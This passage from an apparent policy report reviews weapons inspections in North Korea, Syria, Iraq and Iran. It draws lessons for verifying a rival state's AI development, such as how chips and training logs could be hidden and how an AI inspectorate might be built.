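Before the trip, DIA analysts had shown the team a plastic model of the mountain with a removable peak and a nuclear reactor inside. According to the State Department's report, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999), the team crossed the underground areas several times on a route it planned itself, and measured and videotaped all of them. The tunnels were empty, and almost all were still bare rock.

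The rules put above-ground buildings off-limits, and on the last day soldiers caught an analyst sketching wooden barracks. They held the team in a conference room for hours, surrounded by troops with fixed bayonets. Some of the Americans thought they were about to die. Foreign Ministry officials helped negotiate the team's release, and the Americans left their notebooks behind but took the videotapes home. In its public report, the State Department praised North Korea's "good cooperation" and didn't mention the detention.

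The dispute was over buildings that Wit says didn't matter to the inspection. Inspectors who stray from the agreed route in an AI laboratory might see something far more valuable than a barracks, and their hosts might react at least as badly.

### What nine months could have hidden

The team entered the mountain 276 days after the accusation became public and 65 days after the agreement on access. In Cuba, the Americans had clear photographs four days after Khrushchev's offer. If B's research were running at ten times its old speed, B would make more than seven years of progress in 276 days.

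North Korea also had plenty of time to clean up the site. Niksch mentions earlier reports that it had removed equipment, and skeptics pointed out that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people there before the visit. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, answered that construction hadn't reached the stage where anyone would expect to find nuclear equipment (Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999)).

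North Korea could have trucked machines away before the visit, but it couldn't easily have turned a finished reactor hall back into bare rock. The Americans therefore relied on the shape and condition of the tunnels, which nobody could fake in nine months. They concluded that the site held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, that it was unsuitable for a reactor of the Yongbyon type, and that nobody had ever installed equipment there. The evidence on North Korea's intentions was weaker. FAS reproduces the report's warning that the site could support a nuclear facility later "with substantial modifications."

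The agreement allowed for repeat visits in case North Korea later converted the site. A second team went in May 2000 and found the same empty, unfinished tunnels, according to the *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000). Visiting about once a year was enough, because converting the site would have taken years.

A suspected AI site would be much easier to clear of evidence. If B's 100,000 chips filled 3,000 racks, a crew removing 12 racks a day would finish in 250 days, and B could copy its models and delete its logs within hours. Inspectors could tell from the power supply and cooling plant how much computing the building could hold, but not what B had done there. Yearly visits would also be far too rare, because B could start using a data center again in days.

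### What the visit left open

The United States held off. The day after the team left, Clinton's special envoy, William Perry, arrived in Pyongyang to discuss a major improvement in relations. The inspection also helped the administration meet Congress's conditions for the fuel money. That September, North Korea promised to put off more missile tests, and the United States promised to lift major sanctions. The inspection probably deserves some of the credit, but both governments also wanted the 1994 deal to survive.

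Critics in Congress were not reassured. In November 1999 the *Report to The Speaker* (1999), by a group of House Republicans called the North Korea Advisory Group, presented significant evidence that North Korea was still working on nuclear weapons and trying to acquire uranium enrichment technology. It also cited an estimate that the country had 8,000 underground structures. Most presumably had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, but one team spending three days at each would have needed about 66 years to visit them all.

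A bomb made from enriched uranium needs no reactor. The centrifuges that enrich the uranium can fit inside an ordinary industrial building, so a search for reactor-sized caverns wouldn't find them. In March 2000 Clinton told Congress he couldn't certify that North Korea wasn't acquiring enriched uranium for weapons. Wit says the administration planned to inspect other suspicious sites, but those visits never happened after George W. Bush became president.

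In October 2002 American diplomats confronted North Korea with evidence of a secret program. American officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Discloses Secret Nuclear Arms Program* said the North Koreans first denied it, then a senior official admitted to the program "and more." In November the organization supplying the fuel oil voted to stop the shipments, and the 1994 deal collapsed. Wit puts much of the blame on Bush's advisers, who he says chose to confront North Korea over suspected cheating. The collapse also ended an eight-year freeze on plutonium production. Brookings' *What I Saw in North Korea* reports that about 8,000 used fuel rods, containing enough plutonium for four or five bombs, then went missing.

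North Korea has since declared one enrichment plant, at Yongbyon, and outsiders have long suspected that it has others, according to 38 North's *Underground Areas Identified at the Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2019). More recently, Albright and Faragasso, in *North Korean Probable High Explosive Test Sites*, identified a place one kilometer from the Kumchang-ri tunnels where North Korea probably tested the explosive parts of nuclear weapons. The earliest satellite picture they cite is from 2010, so North Korea may have built the site after the Americans left.

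The clean inspection sharply lowered the odds that the mountain held a reactor. It barely changed the odds of secret nuclear work somewhere in the country, because a state can do such work at another site.

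## Syria, 2013: chemical weapons given up to avert air strikes

Foreign inspectors arrived in Syria during a civil war, 22 days after Russia proposed the deal that let them in. They had a legal right to visit any site in the country. None of the other four crises put new inspectors on the ground so quickly. In North Korea, the United States needed 276 days to get a team inside one mountain. The inspectors in Syria oversaw the removal of all the chemicals the government declared, but it hadn't declared everything.

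### From the attack to the last shipment

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. They killed an estimated 1,400 people (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). UN investigators, already in Damascus to look into earlier reports, confirmed a chemical attack "on a relatively large scale" whose victims included children. President Obama blamed the government of Bashar al-Assad, prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. Before Congress voted, Russia, Assad's most powerful backer, proposed putting Syria's chemical weapons under international control.

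| Date | Event | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| August 21, 2013 | Sarin attack on Ghouta | 0 |
| September 9 | Russia makes its proposal | 19 |
| September 12 | Syria tells the UN it will start applying the Chemical Weapons Convention | 22 |
| September 14 | The United States and Russia agree on a framework, and Syria joins the convention | 24 |
| September 19 | Syria hands over a first list of its weapons and sites | 29 |
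| September 27 | The chemical weapons organization and the Security Council adopt a plan | 37 |
| October 1 | Inspectors arrive in Damascus | 41 |
| October 31 | Syria has disabled its declared production equipment | 71 |
| June 23, 2014 | The last declared chemicals leave Syria | 306 |

The framework gave Syria a week to provide a full list of its chemical agents, munitions and sites. Countries that join the convention normally get 30 days, a difference that John Kerry, the American secretary of state, stressed, according to RFE/RL. According to the text, reproduced in *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, Washington and Moscow had already agreed on an estimate of what Syria had. So from September 19, ten days after the offer, outsiders could compare Syria's list with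 their own intelligence.

In October 2013, The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration* reported that Syria's declaration was a third larger than outsiders had assumed. This must have looked like good faith, and it probably largely was. But outsiders had underestimated the arsenal, so Syria could declare more than they expected and still hold something back. An accuser could similarly underestimate how many AI chips a rival has.

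The plan of September 27, set out in OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), gave inspectors 30 days to visit every site on Syria's list. Syria had until November 1 to destroy its equipment for making chemical agents and filling weapons with them, and until mid-2014 to eliminate everything else. This order was sensible because if the deal had collapsed that winter, Syria would still have had its stockpile but would have had trouble making more.

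Shipping the chemicals out was slower. The United States and Russia wanted as much as possible destroyed outside Syria, and the schedule listed by The Trench required the highest-priority chemicals to be gone by December 31. Trucks had to carry them to the coast through a war, and the last load left almost six months after that date. Syria blamed the fighting, while American officials accused it of stalling. The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all the chemicals that Syria shipped out in 2014 and all 27 production facilities it declared, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026).

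### Why it went so fast

On the day the United States and Russia agreed on the framework, Obama said the plan "emerged only with a credible threat of U.S. military action," and he kept American forces in the region in case diplomacy failed (remarks quoted in Common Dreams, 2013). The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become "an enormous liability" to Assad, who could no longer use them and could escape punishment only by giving them up.

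Assad gave up most of his chemical weapons to avoid air strikes that might never have come. Britain's parliament had voted against joining them, and the US Congress looked likely to refuse as well. An uncertain threat can work, at least when the accused can meet the demand without losing power.

Russia's sponsorship mattered at least as much. Russia had Syria's agreement before it signed anything with the Americans, whereas Khrushchev couldn't deliver the inspections he had promised in Cuba because he hadn't asked Castro. Russia also helped the Americans draft the rules, and its support eased the plan's approval by two international bodies. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council generally works by consensus, according to Horner's *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms*, and Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The Security Council unanimously endorsed the plan on September 27, a few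 hours after the OPCW approved it.

The Security Council's resolution made the plan binding on Syria. The framework said that if Syria cheated, the Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and force. Kerry explained that the United States and Russia would then seek a further resolution. Russia, which had made the deal possible, could veto that resolution and so protect Syria from the consequences of breaking the deal.

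Inspectors could reach Damascus four days later only because the OPCW already had them. It had been at work since 1997, and its staff had overseen the destruction of chemical weapons in several countries, including the United States and Russia. The convention already defined chemical weapons and production facilities and set out how to verify their destruction and handle a state's secrets, so nobody had to negotiate those rules in September 2013.

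The plan also relaxed the OPCW's normal rules by letting it rehire inspectors whose terms had recently expired. Because inspectors could serve only seven years, there were trained former staff to call back. Syria had agreed to apply the convention provisionally, so inspections could begin 13 days before it formally took effect there.

One case can't show how much each of these causes contributed, but the dates give some idea. Syria took three days to turn Russia's proposal into a formal commitment, which probably reflects the threat and Russia's influence. Diplomats then took 15 days to settle the framework and turn it into binding rules. Inspectors arrived only four days after that. Without the OPCW, that step could easily have been the longest. The shipments fell behind schedule after an American strike had become less likely, though the war makes it hard to say why.

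### What Syria kept back

The September plan gave inspectors "the immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites" in Syria, including those Syria hadn't declared. The OPCW had to inspect any undeclared site that a member government named, unless its director-general thought the visit unwarranted. In practice, governments could name only the sites they knew about.

The OPCW began to find problems with Syria's declaration in 2014. It has since reported 26 issues, of which it had closed seven by May 2026. The other 19 involve what it calls large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria may never have declared or that nobody has verified. In its May 2026 report to its members, the 152nd in a monthly series, the OPCW still said that the declaration "cannot be considered as accurate and complete."

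The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of chlorine as a weapon, but no deal could have removed it from Syria because towns need it to purify water. Reports of chlorine attacks led the OPCW to set up a fact-finding mission in April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country.

In 2017 Syrian forces attacked civilians in the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin, a weapon that Syria had supposedly given up. In April 2018 chlorine killed people in Douma, near Damascus. Flatoff notes that the United States responded with air strikes both times. The first hit an air base, and Britain and France joined the second. The United States had held off for about three and a half years before the first strike, and both times it acted because of what Assad's forces had done, not because inspectors had reported a violation.

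Neither the inspectors nor the strikes made Syria fully disclose its chemical weapons activities. When the OPCW's members created a team in 2018 to identify who was behind the attacks, Syria refused to give the team visas or access to confidential files, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW*. In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used in three attacks in March 2017, and to resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither. Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports that the members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had done this to any country. It was the strongest penalty the organization had imposed in the eight years since the Ghouta attack.

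### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Within about two months, the OPCW's director-general went to Damascus with a plan, described in Global Issues' *Syria* (2025), to list all the remaining sites, chemicals, documents and people. He could move this quickly because his staff had spent a decade recording discrepancies in Syria's account. An improvised mission would have disbanded in 2014, and much of its knowledge would have been lost.

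Syria had declared 26 locations. The OPCW now has information that more than 100 others may have played a part in the program. Many of these leads will probably come to nothing, but if all of them proved correct, Syria would have declared only about one site in five. By May 2026, inspectors had visited more than 20 of the undeclared locations and thought Syria should have declared at least four of them.

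Inspections are slow even with a cooperative government. Inspectors visited 20 sites in 14 months, and at that rate visiting 100 would take about six years. The regional war forced them to leave in March 2026, and Israel had earlier bombed some of the sites. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared before anyone could account for them. But inspectors also found chemical warfare agents in samples from rotting barrels buried in the ground. Such agents can leave traces for years, unlike deleted AI training logs.

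The biggest find came in May 2026, when a team visiting undeclared sites in the north and center of the country found dozens of hidden bombs and rockets, some of the same type as the rockets used at Ghouta, and thousands of pages of documents. In June the new government amended Syria's declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions, and a previously undeclared chemical used to make nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), a transcript of a Security Council meeting. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions Syria had destroyed under inspection since 2014.

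By then the OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights. In early November its inspectors found what they think is more equipment for producing or using chemical weapons (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). Later that month Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile. Its ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, told *Arms Control Today* that he doesn't expect a completely accurate declaration even now.

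### Was it a good deal?

The case for the deal is that it got rid of about 1,300 tons of chemicals without a strike. Bombing could not have done that, and American planners had good reason to avoid the storage sites because a hit could have spread poison over nearby towns. The strikes of 2017 and 2018 did not reveal the hidden weapons, which were still there in 2026. In 2014 the Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria, where it could have seized any nerve agent or ingredients it found.

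The argument against the deal is that it protected a government that cheated on it. The framework gave Assad's government the main responsibility for keeping inspectors safe, which made it a partner of Washington, which had been about to bomb it. Assad kept enough sarin, or the means to make it, to kill again. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria, and the promised penalties never came. Assad stayed in power for 11 more years and could use chlorine and conventional bombs throughout.

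Russia has a third view. Its representative told the Security Council in September 2026 that the OPCW had politicized the Syrian case and dragged it out for more than ten years, and would have closed it much earlier if it had worked honestly. The finds of 2026 make this hard to believe, because inspectors might never have looked for the 42 bombs if the OPCW had closed the case when Russia wanted.

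The deal was probably a better way to deal with Syria's chemical weapons than the strikes it replaced, which were never meant to disarm the country. It was a much worse response to the killing of civilians, most of whom died from other weapons. The critics are also right that Washington gave up its best leverage early. Once the declared chemicals were gone, it had no comparable threat to press Assad about the undeclared ones.

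An accuser in an AI standoff might find it harder to accept that some chips had stayed hidden. The chemical weapons Syria hid were terrible for the people they were used on, but they couldn't change the balance of power between states. Hidden AI chips might change it if there were enough of them to run hundreds of thousands of research agents.

### No one to send

The plan for Syria took up only about three pages, because the Chemical Weapons Convention had already settled most of the details. AI has no standing inspectorate. If B accepted inspections, A and B would have to decide who the inspectors would be, what they would look for, which records they could take away and who would examine those records. The tools for this work are mostly still prototypes. The outside evaluators at American AI companies have some of the right skills but no authority from any government.

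The OPCW began work more than four years after the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993. An AI inspectorate could start smaller, with two governments and a few agreed definitions. Its inspectors could spend years without a crisis practicing at sites in both countries, which would also give each government time to find out what it was unwilling to show them.

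## Iraq, 2002–03: inspections accepted, invasion anyway

Iraq accepted inspectors in 2002 under threat of invasion. They found no banned weapons programs apart from a missile whose range slightly exceeded the permitted limit, and the United States invaded anyway in 2003. Syria admitted inspectors in 2013 under the lesser threat of air strikes, and the United States held off on attacking for more than three years.

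After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and any missile with a range over 150 kilometers. UN inspectors destroyed much of the arsenal but left in December 1998, when a military strike was imminent. For nearly three years Iraq refused to admit their successors, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, handled nuclear matters.

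### An offer and its reception

On September 12, 2002, President Bush called on the UN to enforce its resolutions on Iraq and strongly implied that the United States would act if the UN didn't. Four days later, Iraq's foreign minister wrote that inspectors could return "without conditions". In a statement the same day, the White House said, "This is not a matter of inspections," and called the letter a tactic that would fail (reprinted in Acronym Institute, *Iraq Letter to UN Secretary-General on Weapons Inspections & US/Russia Reaction*, 2002).

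Most of the dates below come from the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*.

| Date | Iraq and the inspectors | The United States |
|---|---|---|
| September 16, 2002 | Iraq agrees to let inspectors return | Dismisses the offer |
| November 8–27 | The Security Council adopts Resolution 1441, Iraq accepts it and inspections begin | Co-sponsors the resolution |
| December 7 | Iraq submits a declaration of its weapons programs | On December 19, Secretary of State Colin Powell calls the gaps in it another breach |
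| January 27, 2003 | Blix reports good access but little new evidence, and ElBaradei asks for a few more months | On February 5, Powell presents American intelligence to the Council |
| February 14 | Blix and ElBaradei report some improvement | On February 24, co-sponsors a resolution saying Iraq has missed its final opportunity |
| March 7 | ElBaradei reports no sign of a revived nuclear program, and Blix says he needs months | Co-sponsors a draft with a deadline of March 17 |
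| March 17–18 | The UN withdraws its inspectors | Bush gives Saddam Hussein and his sons 48 hours to leave Iraq |
| March 19 | Blix presents a plan for the remaining work | Invades |

The first inspectors started work 72 days after Iraq's offer. The Council took 53 of those days to adopt Resolution 1441, because the United States wanted stronger inspection rules. The inspectors needed only 19 more days because UNMOVIC had been preparing for almost three years and the IAEA had kept a small Iraq office open.

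Under the text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), inspectors could enter any building, including presidential palaces, stop all traffic around a site, and interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. An accused superpower would be very unlikely to accept such strong terms.

### Sixteen weeks of inspections

The Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* counts 731 UNMOVIC inspections at 411 sites and 237 IAEA inspections at 148 sites. UN inspectors had never visited 115 of these sites before.

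UNMOVIC built up a staff of 260 in Iraq from nothing within two months, about 100 of them inspectors, Blix reported in *An Update on Inspection* (2003). Inspectors arrived unannounced at military bases, universities and private homes, sometimes on Christmas or New Year's Day, and at some sites used ground-penetrating radar to look for hidden rooms. Blix said in his *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that he had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where his teams were going.

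The IAEA had far fewer people. According to the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003), teams averaging 14 inspectors and other experts went through more than 1,600 buildings. They also sampled Iraq's main rivers and drove radiation detectors about 8,000 kilometers around the country. A small team could check so much partly because nuclear work leaves physical traces.

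The inspectors found a handful of empty chemical warheads, and intelligence led them to some 3,000 pages in a scientist's home, many of them about enriching uranium with lasers. Their most important discovery concerned the Al Samoud 2, a missile that Iraq had declared and that had flown 183 kilometers in a test. Iraq argued that the missile was legal, but an international panel of experts disagreed, and Iraq began destroying its stock while an invasion force gathered nearby. By the Arms Control Association's count, it had destroyed 72 when the inspectors left. Blix's *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* (2003) mention the destruction of 50 of the 75 deployed missiles, so the higher figure probably includes missiles that Iraq had not yet deployed.

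UNMOVIC asked to interview 54 scientists privately but managed to do so with only 14. Many of the others insisted on having an official in the room or a tape recorder running, perhaps so they could later prove to their government that they had said nothing wrong.

On March 7 Blix told the Council that the main remaining tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months". The IAEA later estimated that it had needed another two to three months to give credible assurance about the nuclear program. In his *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC* (2003), Blix said he would rather have twice as much good information about where to look than twice as many inspectors.

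The inspectors turned out to be right about the main question. PBS (2004) reports that Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for weapons after the invasion, concluded that Iraq had chosen not to hold militarily significant amounts of banned weapons between the two wars. The inspectors did miss many older weapons, since American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions dating from the 1980s in the years after the invasion.

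### Why clean findings did not persuade Washington

The Council had required Iraq to prove that its weapons were gone. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons and its remaining nerve agent in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present, and that it had no more documents to show. Proving this 12 years later was very hard. Iraq claimed, for example, to have destroyed 157 bombs built to carry biological agents. Excavations accounted for 128 of them, and the liquid in two tested positive for anthrax. This supported Iraq's account of the bombs but did not show how much anthrax it had made.

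Disclosure could even make Iraq look worse. Iraq had told inspectors that it dropped 19,500 chemical bombs between 1983 and 1988, during its war with Iran. It then handed over an air force document that put the number at 13,000. The 6,500 missing bombs would have held about 1,000 tons of chemical agent, which Blix had to list as unaccounted for. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) writes that Iraq's leaders had been in a bind since 1991 because neither further admissions nor further denials were likely to get sanctions lifted.

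Blix warned the Council not to assume that something existed just because nobody could account for it. Powell saw the same gaps as evidence of deception, and Iraq's past gave him grounds for suspicion. According to the Arms Control Association, Iraq had denied for four years in the 1990s that it had a biological weapons program. Its December 2002 declaration was about 12,000 pages long, mostly reprints. One reprinted document lacked a table recording the import of 650 kilograms of material for growing bacteria, enough to produce about 5,000 liters of concentrated anthrax. Someone had renumbered the pages, so Blix thought the omission looked deliberate.

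Powell also pointed out that in 1991 the IAEA had been days away from concluding that Iraq had no nuclear program, and then discovered that it had one. An accuser who remembers such an episode will doubt that inspectors can find what is there. Suppose Washington was 90 percent sure that Iraq had banned weapons and thought inspectors had an even chance of finding them. A clean result would have lowered its confidence only to 82 percent. On March 7, ElBaradei reported that documents about an Iraqi uranium purchase in Niger were fakes, but this did not change Powell's position either.

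The troops made waiting harder, because keeping an invasion force in place for months is expensive and withdrawing it without a clear success would have been embarrassing. According to the United Nations (2003) summary of the March 7 debate, France's foreign minister objected that the military timetable must not set the schedule for inspections. Syria's foreign minister complained that some people thought so large a force could not "go back to their barracks empty-handed". In an AI crisis, the accusing state A might be under less of this pressure, because a planned cyberattack doesn't need an army camped abroad. But B could find and fix the weakness A meant to exploit, so A might still feel it had to act soon.

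### An accuser that wanted more than disarmament

The United States also wanted more than disarmament. During 2002, several senior officials questioned the value of inspections and said that only overthrowing Saddam would guarantee that Iraq stayed disarmed. That September, official American policy was to seek "regime change" while supporting the UN's efforts, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN-Iraq Talks Fail to Yield Progress on Inspections*.

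Scholars still disagree about what drove the decision to invade. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq* (2023) divides them into two schools. The security school thinks the Bush administration mainly feared that Iraq's weapons and links to terrorists would together threaten the United States. The hegemony school thinks the administration mainly wanted to preserve and extend American dominance, partly by spreading liberal democracy.

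If the hegemony school is right, nothing Blix could have reported would have prevented the war. If the security school is right, a clean report could have helped in principle, but the September 11 attacks had made leaders much less willing to take chances. Vice President Dick Cheney said in August 2002 that "the risks of inaction are far greater than the risk of action." For example, an accuser that would lose 30 by attacking and 1,000 by wrongly holding off would hold off only if it thought the danger was less than 3 percent likely to be real. If it started out 90 percent sure, a clean report could satisfy it only if inspectors had a 99.7 percent chance of finding any weapons, which no inspection has in practice.

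The final ultimatum is strong evidence that Washington wanted more than disarmament. On March 17, 2003, Bush demanded that Saddam and his sons leave Iraq, which had nothing to do with what inspectors could check. The White House statement of September 16, 2002, is further evidence, because it rejected Iraq's offer to readmit inspectors before they had visited any sites.

In an AI standoff, A might say that it feared a secret project when it wanted to stop B from having advanced AI at all. B would then take a serious risk by opening its data centers. B could test A's intentions by asking it to write down, before the first visit, which findings would end the threat. Blix's staff drew up something similar, a list of open questions with steps Iraq could take to settle each one. Powell told the Council on March 7 that the answer did not depend on more benchmarks.

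### Cooperation under threat

Supporters of the war had a serious argument that Iraq cooperated only because an army was on its way. Iraq had refused to admit UNMOVIC for nearly three years, and talks in March, May and July 2002 did not change this. It agreed to admit inspectors four days after Bush's speech at the UN. Blix said that the easy access to sites might well be due to "strong outside pressure". ElBaradei and the Russian foreign minister, who both wanted inspections to continue, also partly credited pressure. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, argued that only a credible threat of force could disarm Iraq peacefully.

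They were probably right about the threat, but their argument supported keeping the troops in place more than using them. The pressure was working, and Iraq had been cooperating more actively since late January. In the week or so before March 7, seven scientists agreed to private interviews on UNMOVIC's terms. Only three had done so before.

Washington gave Iraq little credit for any of this. Powell said that a government that had truly decided to disarm would cooperate with enthusiasm. But outsiders cannot tell whether a government under threat is cooperating out of enthusiasm or fear. An Iraq that was hiding weapons might also have admitted inspectors to avoid an invasion, so its consent was weaker evidence that it had disarmed than it would have been without the threat. Duelfer later called the admission of inspectors a "key indicator" that Iraq had no large stockpiles, but few people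 in Washington saw it that way before the invasion.

Blix often compared Iraq with South Africa, which decided on its own to dismantle its nuclear weapons and then welcomed inspectors. Even with full cooperation, South Africa needed two years to convince the world that it had disarmed. The American draft gave Iraq ten days, while France and Russia proposed a progress report 120 days after the Council adopted a work program, which would have meant mid-July at the earliest.

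Washington could reasonably doubt that Iraq would keep cooperating once the troops had gone home, since Iraq's promises could not guarantee it. The inspectors' answer was permanent monitoring, which both agencies planned to continue after the disarmament work ended. It is much less certain that anyone would have paid to keep enough troops nearby to enforce it.

### Records from before the crisis

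Iraq did much better on the questions for which it had kept records. American officials suspected that it had tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes for uranium centrifuges. Iraq said they were for rockets, and supplied design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples. The IAEA checked these against interviews and concluded that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Powell still disagreed, but others could examine most of the evidence. The IAEA's work was also easier because it had settled all the main nuclear questions by 1998 and had only four years to catch up on.

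UNMOVIC had no such help with anthrax. It worked during the same months and under the same rules, but the United Nations' *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes* (2003) reports that its long list of unresolved items was no shorter when the inspectors left. Duelfer found that Saddam's government had been careful to avoid written records. Blix assumed that such a bureaucratic state must have some and kept asking for them.

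A state accused of secret AI research could easily end up in the same position as Iraq. Past computing leaves even less physical evidence than anthrax poured into the ground, and records alone can't distinguish chips crushed without a witness from chips moved to a hidden site. If B began keeping careful logs on the day A accused it, they would not cover the months that worried A, and A could dismiss any older logs as forgeries. B would need to have started years before the accusation, giving a neutral party digital fingerprints of its logs as it made them and inviting someone to watch when it scrapped old chips.

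## Iran, 2003–2026: monitored halts, then war

Iran stopped parts of its nuclear program under inspection in 2003, 2004 and 2014, and in 2015 it accepted limits meant to last ten years or more. Its inspectors had working plants to watch, unlike those in Iraq, who had been looking for weapons that no longer existed. The United States abandoned the 2015 deal in 2018. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on February 28, 2026.

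The dispute was mostly about enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that splits easily. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235. Power reactors usually need 3 to 5 percent, and nuclear weapons about 90 percent. Iran enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in thousands of centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make material for reactors or bombs, so a halt had to specify which ones would stop and what the others could produce.

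| | Tehran, October 2003 | Paris, November 2004 | Geneva, November 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from agreement to start | 20 days | 8 days | 57 days |
| First check by inspectors | At least 48 days after the agreement | Within 11 days | On the day it began |
| What stopped | Running centrifuges and, for a few months, most work on making them | All enrichment and conversion work | Enrichment above 5 percent, new centrifuges, main work on the Arak reactor |
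| Inspectors' access | Monthly at the pilot plant | Seals and cameras on centrifuge parts and gas production | Daily at both enrichment plants |
| What Iran received | No referral to the Security Council | No referral, plus talks on trade and security | About $7 billion, by an American estimate |
| How it ended | Iran resumed making centrifuges within eight months | Iran resumed conversion after about eight months | The 2015 deal replaced it |

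### An argument about what "suspension" meant

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group exposed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The United States wanted the IAEA's board to refer Iran to the Security Council, and American troops had just overthrown the government of neighboring Iraq. The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran instead. On October 21, 2003, Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, disclose its past work and apply the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors into more places at shorter notice.

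Iran told the IAEA on November 10 that it had stopped all activities at Natanz and would not produce feed gas for enrichment. Inspectors visited the site between December 8 and 16, according to the IAEA (2004). They then returned every month to review camera recordings and check the seals on equipment. The halt held at the pilot plant, but the two sides argued about other issues for much of 2004.

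The IAEA described the dispute over what Iran's halt covered in a November 2004 report. Iran's first definition of the halt left out existing contracts for centrifuge parts. In February 2004 Iran agreed to stop making the parts, but then said that three private companies would continue because of contract disputes. That spring it planned to test a production line for uranium hexafluoride. The IAEA said the test would involve enough material to count as producing feed gas for centrifuges. Iran replied that it had never promised not to produce the gas.

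In June Iran announced that it would resume making and assembling centrifuges. The IAEA let Iranian staff remove its seals with no inspector present. By October 10 they had assembled 135 new rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges, which brought the total at Natanz to 1,274. Iran wouldn't let inspectors seal the new rotors, and the IAEA wrote that without seals its monitoring of this work couldn't be considered effective.

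The agreement reached in Paris that November closed these gaps by listing the activities one by one, from importing centrifuge parts to testing conversion lines. On November 25, three days after the halt began, ElBaradei said his staff had verified all of it except for 20 sets of centrifuge parts that Iran wanted to keep for research (ElBaradei, 2004, *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*). Within days Iran agreed to put them under surveillance (ElBaradei, 2004, *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*).

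Verification was quick because the inspectors already knew the sites and had lists of the equipment. But Iran had made 3.5 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride between the board's September meeting and the start of the halt. In an AI standoff, B could similarly rush to finish a training run after offering a halt but before inspectors applied the seals.

### Why the early halts collapsed

Kerr's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* describes how Iran avoided the Security Council despite American objections. The Paris text, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 26 November 2004* (2004), called the suspension voluntary and promised negotiations on economic cooperation and security. An Iranian negotiator quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring* said the halt would last while negotiations moved forward and that the Europeans should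 start delivering.

Iran most wanted a change in American policy, which the Europeans couldn't deliver. The Europeans also wanted Iran to give up enrichment for the long term, while Iran saw the halt as temporary. In March 2005 Iran proposed a limited program that would start with about 3,000 centrifuges, but the Europeans insisted on none. That August Iran rejected the Europeans' proposal and restarted its conversion plant at Isfahan. It broke the seals at Natanz in January 2006, and the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council the next month. Iran then stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

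By 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and under the 2015 deal the Europeans and Americans let it keep 5,060 running. In hindsight, the Europeans seem to have made a mistake in 2005 by holding out for zero centrifuges, although they had reason to doubt that Iran would have stopped at 3,000.

The checks in this period covered Iran's declared sites much better than the rest of the country. In November 2004 the IAEA could account for all of Iran's declared nuclear material, but could not rule out undeclared material. That summer, inspectors had taken soil samples at Lavisan-Shian, a military research site in Tehran that Iran had razed. They found no nuclear material in the samples, but the IAEA warned that the razing would have made any such material very hard to detect. Many years later the agency concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium metal there in 2003.

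### A partial halt that held

Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the early halts, became Iran's president in August 2013. On November 24 his government reached an interim agreement in Geneva with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The agreement let Iran keep enriching uranium, but only up to 5 percent, much as an AI halt might leave the chips on but restrict their use.

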